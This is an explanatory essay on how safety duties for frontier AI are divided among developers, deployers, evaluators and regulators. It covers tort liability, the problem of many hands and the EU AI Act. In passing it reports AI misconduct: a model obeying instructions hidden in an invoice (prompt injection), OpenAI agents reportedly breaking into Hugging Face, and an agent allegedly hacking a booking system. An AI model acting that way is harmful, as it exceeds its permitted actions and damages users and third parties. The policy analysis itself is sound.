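# Who Owes Duties for the Safety of Frontier AI When Responsibility Is Spread Across Many Parties

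## What it means to owe a safety duty when many parties are involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these models, but they depend on other companies for chips, computing power and money. Still other companies turn the models into products. Governments regulate some of this work and buy some of the results. When a system causes harm, or looks likely to, people ask who had a duty to prevent it. A duty is a requirement to do or prevent something, and a party owes it before any harm occurs.

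### The parties

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) starts its description of the supply chain with the developer, the organisation that trains the model. (EU law uses "provider" for the party that places the model on the market.) Other firms then adapt the model for a particular purpose, typically on a cloud company's computers. A user gets output from the adapted system. The last party is the recipient, who experiences what the system does without having helped produce it. For example, a person whose loan application an AI system rejects is a recipient.

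The word "deployer" causes some confusion because Reed and colleagues use it for the firm that adapts a model, while the EU's AI Act applies it to an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The EU sense is more useful for working out who owes which duties, because it distinguishes the company that builds a medical assistant from the hospital that relies on it.

Suppliers of specialised chips and the investors who pay for those chips are upstream of the developer. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, often with only the access the developer chooses to give them. *Criteria for a theory of functional responsibility for AI as sociotechnical systems* (Di Stasio, Buda and Primiero, 2026) treats verification as a separate level of responsibility between building a system and using it, and notes that who verifies depends mainly on political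 decisions about regulation. Regulators make and enforce rules within one jurisdiction. States create the regulators and deal with other states.

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) list regulators and certification bodies among the institutions that may themselves bear responsibility for an AI incident. They do not include the AI system among the duty-holders. It can have tasks, but it is not a legal person in any legal system, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

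### Duty, cause, liability and accountability

Porter and colleagues use a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four senses of "responsible". A party is causally responsible for an event if its conduct was a cause, even a minor one. They suggest testing this by asking whether the conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event. Role-responsibility covers the tasks and the moral and legal duties that come with a position. Liability is a legal requirement to pay or face a penalty after harm or a breach. Moral responsibility concerns authorship of the event and blame for it.

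The political scientist Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* (2006) gives the standard definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a developer that posts its safety test results online is transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can question it about them and it may face consequences as a result.

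An invented case shows how far these ideas can come apart. A developer sells access to a model that can operate other software. An outside evaluator finds that the model obeys instructions hidden in documents, and tells the developer, which releases the model anyway and warns nobody. A software firm builds an invoice-paying assistant on the model and tests it with reasonable care. A bank installs the assistant, also with reasonable care. Then a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant sends customers' money abroad. Suppose that local law makes banks refund such losses whatever precautions they took, that the developer's contracts validly exclude claims for damages, and that the only regulator on the scene supervises banks. Leaving the fraudster aside, the positions are these:

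| Party | Contributed to the loss | Breached a duty | Liable | Accountable to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes: no fix and no warning | No | No |
| Cloud company running the model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Software firm | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bank | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator | No | Unclear: it told only the developer | No | No |

The bank refunds the loss and explains itself although it did nothing wrong, while the developer, which broke its duty to warn, does neither. Without a fraudster, there would have been no loss for anyone to cause or refund, but the developer would still have broken that duty.

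The software firm is not at fault because it owed only due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A party can meet this duty even if harm follows. Porter and colleagues contrast this kind of duty of care with an absolute duty, which must be met regardless of the effort, time or cost. They also give four criteria for assigning responsibility sensibly: it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the bearer's other duties. Telling an engineer to deliver on time fails the last criterion if meeting the deadline means skipping safety work.

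### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses were to assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped to cause the outcome and whether that official acted knowingly and without compulsion.

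Assigning responsibility mostly means judging excuses, and the most important one for AI is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, concedes that this is often true in organisations, because people there are replaceable. But if the excuse is valid for one person, it is valid for every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. If two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day, and either model alone would have been enough for an attacker, neither publication was strictly necessary for the attack. But each would have been necessary without the other, so both companies count as causes under Thompson's test.

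That reply works better for assigning blame than for preventing harm. A developer cannot clear itself by pointing to a rival, but holding back might still have protected nobody. A test for causation cannot settle whether the developer then owes only restraint or also some effort to get the rival to hold back.

Thompson is similarly strict about ignorance as an excuse. An executive who did not foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as when a drilling crew has strong incentives to finish fast. The excuse "I had no choice" usually means only that the speaker did not choose the options. Thompson writes that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to demand safety spending that matched the risk.

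Even after all this, Thompson finds that the sum of every individual's fault in an oil spill or a financial crisis can still look small beside the damage. To prevent future disasters, he proposes that an organisation give specific people the job of monitoring its structure and changing it, or recommending changes, where it is likely to produce them. If these overseers neglect the job, everyone knows whom to blame. He admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more people. The overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, which conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from friendly relations with insiders.

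Bovens considers the same problem from the position of a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that is trying to find someone to question. Many people handle each decision, and people leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. He calls the result "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He sets out four strategies for the forum, which can call to account the organisation itself, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each member for his or her own contribution. For sanctions, he considers the last of these the most morally adequate, and he thinks that holding any member answerable for everything suits only special cases such as small collegiate bodies. Holding the organisation to account has a practical advantage, because the forum need not work out which official did what. It also need not settle whether the organisation is a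 group agent, one with a decision procedure that lets it form and act on its own judgements, because, as Thompson points out, authorities can fine a company either way.

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors, defines the problem more narrowly than Thompson does. It arises when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not reasonable to hold any individual in it responsible. Thompson's description also covers cases where an individual may be responsible but is hard to identify. Better record-keeping could help in those cases, but not in van de Poel's, where there is no such individual to find. Van de Poel's version is close to what other writers call a responsibility gap, in which it seems that someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible.

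Van de Poel and his co-authors also separate five meanings of responsibility and describe a version of the many-hands problem for each. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern something that has already happened, while obligation and virtue are forward-looking. The problem can therefore arise before anything has gone wrong, when a group could do something that needs doing but no member has an obligation to do it. A safety duty is forward-looking in this sense. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* makes the same distinction between cases in which something went wrong and nobody knows who was responsible, and cases that call for collective action.

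It is harder to say how a party comes to have such an obligation. One way, according to the book, is to be the party best placed to bring about the desired result. The review objects that even a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, should not accept this as it stands, because the best-placed party might do more good elsewhere. For example, an evaluator may be better placed than anyone to test one model but still have good reason to assign its limited staff to a riskier one. Being able to prevent a harm counts towards having a duty to prevent it, but is not enough to establish that duty.

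### Three ways in which responsibility spreads

Thompson and Bovens had large organisations in mind, especially public ones. An AI developer also divides responsibility, on a smaller scale. One team trains the model, another tests it, and executives set the release date. The people in charge can readily address problems caused by this division because they can see most of what happens, or could if they asked, and can reassign tasks.

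Nobody has that power over a supply chain. Reed and colleagues describe how knowledge divides along it. Developers know their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape the system for the setting in which harm occurs. Users know that setting best and may have no idea of flaws that someone upstream has already found. A risk can stay hidden from the user because a supplier keeps it confidential, or because the supplier never noticed it. It can also arise only when one company's component meets another's, in which case nobody could have found it by examining either part alone. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation". (Microsoft, which has a large cloud business of its own, funded the research.)

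Safety duties are also harder to assign across borders, because they differ between countries. A company in one country may train a model, run it on servers in a second and sell it to a firm in a third whose customers live in a fourth. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a conformity assessment of high-risk systems before deployment, while a neighbouring country may have no similar duty. No common authority divides the duties among the parties. International lawyers have proposed shared responsibility as a remedy where several states or organisations act together, but *The duality of shared responsibility* warns that sharing responsibility can itself diffuse it, set off blame games and open new gaps.

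Responsibility for a single incident can be spread within a company, between companies, and across countries. For example, an engineer at a developer might make a hurried decision that leaves a flaw in a model. If the developer doesn't disclose the flaw to a firm that adapts the model, it could cause a loss in a country whose regulator has no authority over the developer.

### Four safety tasks

Safety is also too large a duty for one party to owe. Reed and colleagues find that the regulatory systems they studied take a similar approach, with four main stages: identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failure, and then correcting what failed and improving the safeguards. This approach assumes a single organisation that controls its own process. When many parties are involved, it makes more sense to divide the work according to what each can do.

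Preventing harm means acting before it happens. In the invoice case, the developer could have trained the model to ignore hidden instructions, and the software firm could have capped the payments the assistant makes without human approval.

Stopping harm means interrupting it once it has begun. The bank can switch the assistant off, and the cloud company can cut off the model for every customer at once, but neither can repair the flaw. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event doesn't manage risk effectively when AI systems act autonomously, which makes prevention and the ability to stop a system quickly more important.

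Giving notice means telling those who can act. The evaluator in the example knew of the flaw but had no power over the model. With one message, it could have warned the bank, which controlled its own payments but didn't know of the flaw. The table leaves unclear whether the evaluator owed the bank that warning or had done enough by telling the developer.

Repairing harm means both compensating the people who lost money and correcting whatever failed. These duties can fall to different parties. The bank can refund its customers within a week, but only the developer can retrain the model to fix it.

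### Five answers

Writers on law, ethics and public policy have given broadly five answers to the question of who owes these duties:

- The developer owes the duty first, because it creates the model and decides whether to release it.
- Each party in the supply chain owes the precautions that its own position, knowledge and control make possible.
- Safety duties belong to named people who hold an office, a defined post whose powers and duties pass from one holder to the next.
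- The state must either carry out the duty itself or assign it to someone and make sure that they perform it.
- Everyone who contributes to the risk shares a duty to organise, which means helping to create a group that can do what no one can do alone.

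## The view that the developer owes the duty first

People who think the developer owes the duty first point to its control over the model, its knowledge, its profits, and the fact that it created the risk. The developer makes the model, which includes picking the training data, deciding which behaviour to reward, and running the first safety tests. It also chooses when to release the model and to whom.

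Control is the easiest of these to show. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, reports scores from KORA, a benchmark for AI child safety. On emotional grooming and manipulation, safety scores range from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 to 90% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models rose from 8% (GPT-4o) to 90%, then fell to 77% (GPT-5.4). Hilbert concludes that these differences reflect business choices, not limits of the technology. The scores don't show what developers spent or gave up to make their models safer, but they suggest that developers can change how their models behave.

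Developers also know things that nobody else can. A parent or a doctor might notice one user with signs of psychosis or mania, but only the company can see how many users show them. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users do in a given week, which Hilbert calculates to be 630,000 people, based on 900 million weekly users.

The argument from profit is that it is unfair for a company to keep the revenue from a risky activity and leave strangers to pay for the accidents. On the argument from creating the risk, Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Someone whose tiger injures a neighbour owes compensation even if she took sensible precautions, because she created the risk by bringing the tiger there.

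These grounds can apply to different parties. Investors profit from a model without controlling it. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, created the risk but can no longer withdraw the model. So the case is strongest for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic that trains a model, runs it and sells access to it.

### Negligence, strict liability and the cheapest cost avoider

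Tort law, under which injured people can sue those who harmed them, can hold a developer liable for harm in two main ways. One is negligence, under which a developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts consider how foreseeable the risk was, how grave the harm could be, and how burdensome the safeguards were. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in which leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

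Suppose a $50m precaution would cut the chance of a $10bn loss by one percentage point. The expected saving is 1% of $10bn, or $100m, which is twice the cost, so a developer that omits the precaution is negligent. If the precaution cost $150m instead, the developer could reasonably omit it, and the victims of an accident would get no compensation.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. If the precaution cost $150m, the developer would still leave it out, because paying for accidents would cost less on average, but this time the victims would be compensated. The developer would also have a reason to ask whether the model was worth releasing at all, since taking care would not remove its liability. Like the bank in the invoice case, it could be liable without having breached a duty.

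American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, or "ultrahazardous". Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI qualifies because a serious risk remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. He adds that strict liability would spare judges and juries from having to use the latest research to work out what reasonable care means. Early aviation offers some precedent. *Product liability*, a newspaper editorial reprinted by DT Next, cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on it.

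For now, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some product liability is strict, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This isn't strict liability, as Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* points out. A company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

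Neither standard determines which of several companies should pay. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented them at the lowest cost. Suppose a developer could fix a flaw in its model for $2m, while the 500 firms that use the model would each have to spend $20,000, or $10m in total, to guard against it. The developer is then the cheapest cost avoider. But if the danger comes from one bank's decision to let an assistant make payments of any size, the cheapest cost avoider is the bank, which can set a limit in an afternoon. The test therefore places the cost on the developer for flaws that every customer inherits, and on the deployer for risks that arise from a particular use.

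In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) used an economic model of harm from false AI output to ask whether developers or operators should be liable for it. They found that making operators liable can be desirable only if it gets them to monitor the system, and that the best way to assign liability may change as the technology develops. Their model covers hallucinations, not catastrophes, but the monitoring condition seems just as relevant to catastrophes, because holding a hospital liable for a flaw its staff couldn't have detected won't make anyone safer.

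### Losses larger than the developer

The calculations so far assume the developer can pay. Suppose it is worth $2bn. A $10bn loss would ruin it, but the most it can lose is $2bn. The precaution therefore saves it only 1% of $2bn, or $20m, and costs $50m. A firm that looks only at its own finances will skip the precaution, even though the precaution would save $100m overall and omitting it is negligent. The firm would need at least $5bn in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

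Negligence can soften this problem, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing if harm follows. If the precaution lowers the chance of the loss from 3% to 2%, the $2bn firm can expect to lose 3% of $2bn, or $60m, by omitting it. Spending $50m on the precaution removes that liability, so the firm takes it. Under strict liability the firm would skip the precaution, because it would still be liable for the remaining 2% risk. But the advantage of negligence depends on what victims can prove. Here, two out of three losses would have happened even with the precaution, so a court that requires proof of causation might award nothing.

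Weil has the most developed proposal for losses on this scale. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises his framework as a combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages. The insurance would scale with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. If the $2bn firm had to carry $10bn of cover, an insurer that could verify the precaution should be willing to cut the premium by about $100m, and the firm would then pay for the precaution. This relies on insurers being able to estimate risks that developers themselves understand poorly.

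Punitive damages are for risks that nobody can insure. Suppose that a developer's carelessness creates a 10% chance of a $10m loss and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $1tn loss. The expected cost of the larger loss is $10m, but nobody could collect $1tn from the developer afterwards. A court could instead add $100m to the award whenever the smaller loss occurred. Since that happens one time in ten, the developer would pay an extra $10m on average, which equals the expected cost of the larger loss.

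Weil would allow these damages only where the most cost-effective ways to reduce the ordinary harm also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. He concedes that companies might still work hard to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little to prevent catastrophe. A catastrophe could also happen without a small accident first. In his summary of the paper, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he calls his prescriptions much more controversial than his account of existing law, although he attributes most of the objections to doubts about catastrophic risk or political feasibility.

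The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has drafted a similar bill for American states. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models. The bill's draft findings describe losses too large for any victim, deployer or downstream provider to absorb or insure. That is a good reason not to leave the losses with those parties, but many developers couldn't absorb them either. In its summary of the bill, the institute gives a better argument for singling out developers, which is that victims can't prove negligence when only the companies have access to the evidence about design and training. It also accuses developers of using contracts to push liability onto smaller firms.

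Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, prefers negligence. A developer captures only some of the benefits of its model. If a model helps thousands of organisations find holes in their software, most of the gain goes to them and their customers. A developer that had to pay for all the harm might therefore hold back tools that do more good than harm. A court applying negligence can take those wider benefits into account. Negligence also covers situations that product liability would miss, such as a company's internal use of a model or its failure to prevent theft of the weights.

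He accepts that proving a breach can be an unfair burden, and proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" to lighten it. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family could take the case to a jury based on that behaviour alone, without expert evidence about what the developer did wrong. This would answer much of the institute's complaint about inaccessible evidence without making careful developers pay damages.

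Developers may also avoid looking for dangers if what they find could help someone sue them. That would weaken one reason for giving them the duty, which was that they know the most. Strict liability should help somewhat, since ignorance would no longer be a defence, but Ramakrishnan thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem. He wants regulation that lets government bodies or neutral experts check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks.

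Weil and Ramakrishnan have disagreed about the role of tort law since at least 2024, when Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued that it should mostly fill gaps until regulators could take over. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the core problem because it makes companies bear the risks they impose on others. His argument is convincing for accidents common enough for insurers to price and small enough for companies to pay for. But for very large losses, a court can act only on the smaller accidents that precede them, and a developer that has stopped looking for problems is likely to miss those warnings.

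### The American turn to liability

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration supported liability for AI companies, but used it as a reason not to write new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview in September that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". Eleanor Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that he accused the companies of warning about a 10% chance of extinction while asking the government to relieve them of liability. He also blamed OpenAI's management for an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. He said of AI companies in general, "They can slow down any time they want to."

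*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Maggie Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, agreed with Bessent that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump said that the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic had disclosed a breach, his new Super Intelligence Force told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences.

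Support also came from outside the administration. Toyo Keizai, a Japanese business magazine, counted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who think AI companies should be legally responsible when their systems run out of control. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, agrees and says that current law contains no exemption for AI. Supporters disagree, however, about which legal standard should apply. Bessent and Sacks want to rely on existing law, which for now mostly means negligence. Weil and the Future of Life Institute want strict liability, which would require changing the law or persuading courts to extend it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between those standards a core dispute.

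Legal experts also told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use against companies whose agents cause harm. Courts have set few precedents on who has to pay or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, told her that the law is still unclear on whether AI companies must stop their models from contributing to harm and whether users are also responsible for the instructions they give.

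The editorial proposes bringing more lawsuits so that judges have real cases to work on. That could be slow, because companies can settle the cases that would have set precedents. Ramakrishnan cites Character.AI, a chatbot company that a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, but in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle it, along with four related ones. The families may have received compensation, but other developers still don't know what standard they have to meet.

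### Hilbert's chain of intentions

Hilbert is more optimistic about existing law. He argues that recent American rulings rest on a common principle, which is that responsibility follows the human intentions that shaped a system's behaviour. No machine-learning system can start learning until somebody has specified an objective, such as predicting the next word or earning a high rating from human judges. After that, other people make further choices, which Hilbert sorts into five layers:

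| Layer | Who acts | What they choose or do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Investor, developer | What the system optimises for |
| 1. Training | Developer | Data, design and feedback |
| 2. Deployment | Provider, deployer | Audience, instructions and safeguards |
| 3. Use | User | Prompts, including deliberate misuse |
| 4. Duty of care | User, operator | Watching for harm and correcting it |

A court would then ask the same questions at each layer. It would first ask whether the choice was the party's own intentional conduct and how specific the intention was (attribution). It would next ask whether the choice contributed to the harm and whether that type of harm was foreseeable (causation). Last, it would ask how large the party's share is (apportionment). If the court can't separate the contributions, each party can be liable for the whole harm.

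Hilbert argues that a developer is responsible for the range of outputs it made likely, even though it doesn't choose the particular words a chatbot produces. Its responsibility depends on what it knew or should have known about the dangerous outputs. Hilbert compares the developer to the maker of a fair die, who doesn't choose which number comes up but does choose how many sides the die has and how they are weighted. If the maker knows that a certain run of numbers will cause damage, the maker is responsible for selling the die without a warning or a safer design.

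The framework doesn't always assign the most responsibility to the developer. In one of Hilbert's examples, a chatbot doesn't flag a prompt about a school shooting, even when the user then searches for a specific school's map and local gun shops. He holds the company that designed the chat interface more responsible than the developer of the underlying model, because that company cut the memory between turns and left out safeguards.

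Hilbert acknowledges four gaps in existing law. First, courts struggle to divide liability among many companies. He suggests borrowing from American pollution law, under which each contributor is liable for its share and must prove any claim that it owes less, and he also mentions compensation funds. Second, victims can't see inside models, so he would have courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, unless the company can show that it took adequate care. Third, product liability focuses on the moment of sale, although customers may later remove a model's safeguards. Fourth, lawsuits take years, so he also wants a specialised public agency that could require approval before the riskiest systems reach the market.

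His account is useful against a company that blames the machine, because it shows where people made choices. It is less useful for deciding how much each of them owes. An investor who approved an objective and a developer who ignored a failed safety test both appear in the chain, but only one of them clearly did something wrong. Foreseeability and reasonable care have to separate them, as they do in ordinary negligence. Hilbert's treatment of the final layer is also uneven. His table assigns care after deployment to users and operators, while elsewhere he says that companies must monitor their systems and respond to harm. (He discloses that he has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.)

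### Misuse, competition and harms without a claimant

A developer can owe the first duty to take precautions against misuse it can foresee, even when the user deserves the most blame for the harm. The widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, claiming that the suspect used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The gunman is the one most to blame, whatever the court decides about OpenAI. Hilbert accepts that responsibility could shift towards users as they become better at tricking models into ignoring safeguards, but he would keep the company liable if those safeguards were inadequate. In April 2026 Anthropic took a precaution that no deployer or user could have taken when it delayed the public release of a model because of its hacking abilities, a case Ramakrishnan mentions.

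This reply is weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility from the developer to those who deploy and use such a model. A warning may be fair to a user who chooses to run the model, but it doesn't help the victim of a cyberattack carried out with it. Since the developer can't recall the weights once they are public, it has to fulfil most of its duty before publishing them.

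Some users cause harm without misusing the AI. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If so, the user gave an ordinary instruction, and the developer was much better placed than he was to prevent the hacking.

Developers also argue that competition keeps them from being careful on their own. Hilbert cites a fear, which he traces to Anthropic, that one developer will pause to add safety measures while others continue with weaker ones. Bessent is right that each company could slow down, but one company's restraint may protect nobody, as with the replaceable officials Thompson discusses. The best reply is that liability can apply to rivals too. If every developer has to pay for the harm it causes, a careless one loses some of its advantage. Courts also don't have to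 treat common practice as reasonable care, so a developer can't excuse a missing precaution just by showing that its competitors left it out too. Liability won't restrain a rival that has no assets or customers within the court's reach.

In response to competition, Hilbert proposes shifting resources from preventive safety to care after deployment, with quick compensation for anyone harmed. That might work for a chatbot that gives bad advice, where a company can learn from early complaints. It would work poorly for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because compensation cannot help people the weapon has already killed.

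Finally, some victims may have nobody to sue, because negligence law generally provides no claim for purely financial or emotional injury. Ramakrishnan calls this gap a "remedial black hole." If a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, for example, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone. He wants courts to extend the developer's duty to cover agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them.

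That would help injured people, but if the $2bn firm unreasonably skips its $50m precaution and no accident follows, there is no victim to bring a claim. A catastrophe might also leave no one alive to bring one. Weil's punitive damages address such risks only when a smaller accident happens first. Defenders of the developer's duty can reply that it doesn't depend on a claimant, since the firm breached it as soon as it released the model without the precaution. But someone other than a victim would have to enforce the duty, and would need the power to inspect the developer's work before anything went wrong.

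## The view that each party owes what its place in the supply chain requires

The same AI model can draft a shop's emails or help a hospital decide which patients to see first. A mistake that wastes a few minutes in the shop could kill someone in the hospital, and the developer may not know that either customer exists. On the supply-chain view, each party should take the precautions that its own knowledge and control make possible, because safety depends too much on how people use a system for any single company to owe most of the duty.

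### Why duties might follow knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues defend this view for regulated firms such as banks. They draw on Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that holding a party accountable makes sense only if it knows about a risk and can control it. In an AI supply chain, the party that knows about a risk tends not to be the one that can control it, so a rule that puts every duty on one party will hold it liable for things it couldn't have known or changed. Reed and colleagues would still hold the bank mainly responsible for its own services, but they want regulators to consider also what the developer and the firms in between contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

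Some risks arise only once someone uses a model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine as an agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human supervision. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was one informal trial, but the system's performance at Anthropic was a poor guide to how it performed at the newspaper.

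Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that developers can't deal with all of an agent's risks in advance, because they can't foresee which tools, permissions and surroundings customers will give it. But they don't want to shift every duty downstream. Stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, for example, is more reliable if the developer does it once than if every customer builds its own filter. This reasoning is close to Calabresi's about the cheapest cost avoider. They also warn that American software companies have sometimes made users responsible for managing risks they had little practical control over.

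This view faces a difficulty because parties can choose how much they know and control. A developer gives up control when it publishes a model's weights, and a hospital can stay ignorant of a model's flaws by never asking about them. If duties depended only on what each party actually knew and controlled, both could escape them this way. The view therefore must also count what a party should have known and the control it should have kept, much as Thompson refuses to excuse an executive who should have expected a mistake.

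### How the EU's AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, starting with the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

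The provider must keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to firms that build on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

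Systemic risks are specific to the most advanced models and can have a significant impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. It can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, every such provider assesses four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back.

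A company that builds a product on the model is a system provider. Most of its duties apply only if the product is high-risk. A product is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as employment or education. An organization that uses the product, such as a hospital or a bank, is the deployer.

| Party | Main safety duties | Start date |
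|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and explain its limitations to firms that build on it | August 2025 |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks throughout the system's life and make it accurate, robust and secure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
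| Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor the system and keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect in July 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the high-risk rules to leave time for technical standards. Until December 2027, most of the Act's safety duties in force fall on model providers, so in practice the EU is closer to the developer-first view than the full text suggests.

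Some duties further down the chain start earlier. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans providers from selling AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and from selling systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this use. It also bans deployers from using AI systems to make such images. Each party is responsible for something within its own power, and neither can excuse itself by blaming the other.

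A company's role can also change. Suppose a software firm sells a general office assistant, and a retailer sets it up to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider, so the retailer would take on the duties to manage risks and make the system accurate. Since the Omnibus, the software firm has had to provide technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the assistant for high-risk uses. The retailer would then have the provider's duties without the information it needs to perform them. It could avoid those duties by not using the assistant to rank applicants, which is presumably what the software firm's exclusion is meant to achieve.

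Draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 would make it harder for the software firm to rely on a disclaimer. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, the contracts and the terms of service. If those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable, ruling them out in the terms won't be enough. The software firm would then have owed the provider's duties itself.

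Deployers have the lightest duties, although they decide which tools an agent can use and what it may do without approval. Gardhouse and colleagues find this concerning because the deployer may have more control over a working agent than anyone else. They also think the duty to inform downstream firms is too vague. A developer must give these firms a "good understanding" of its model, but might only say that the model performs well on most tasks and add a few general caveats. The Act gives the firms few ways to insist on more.

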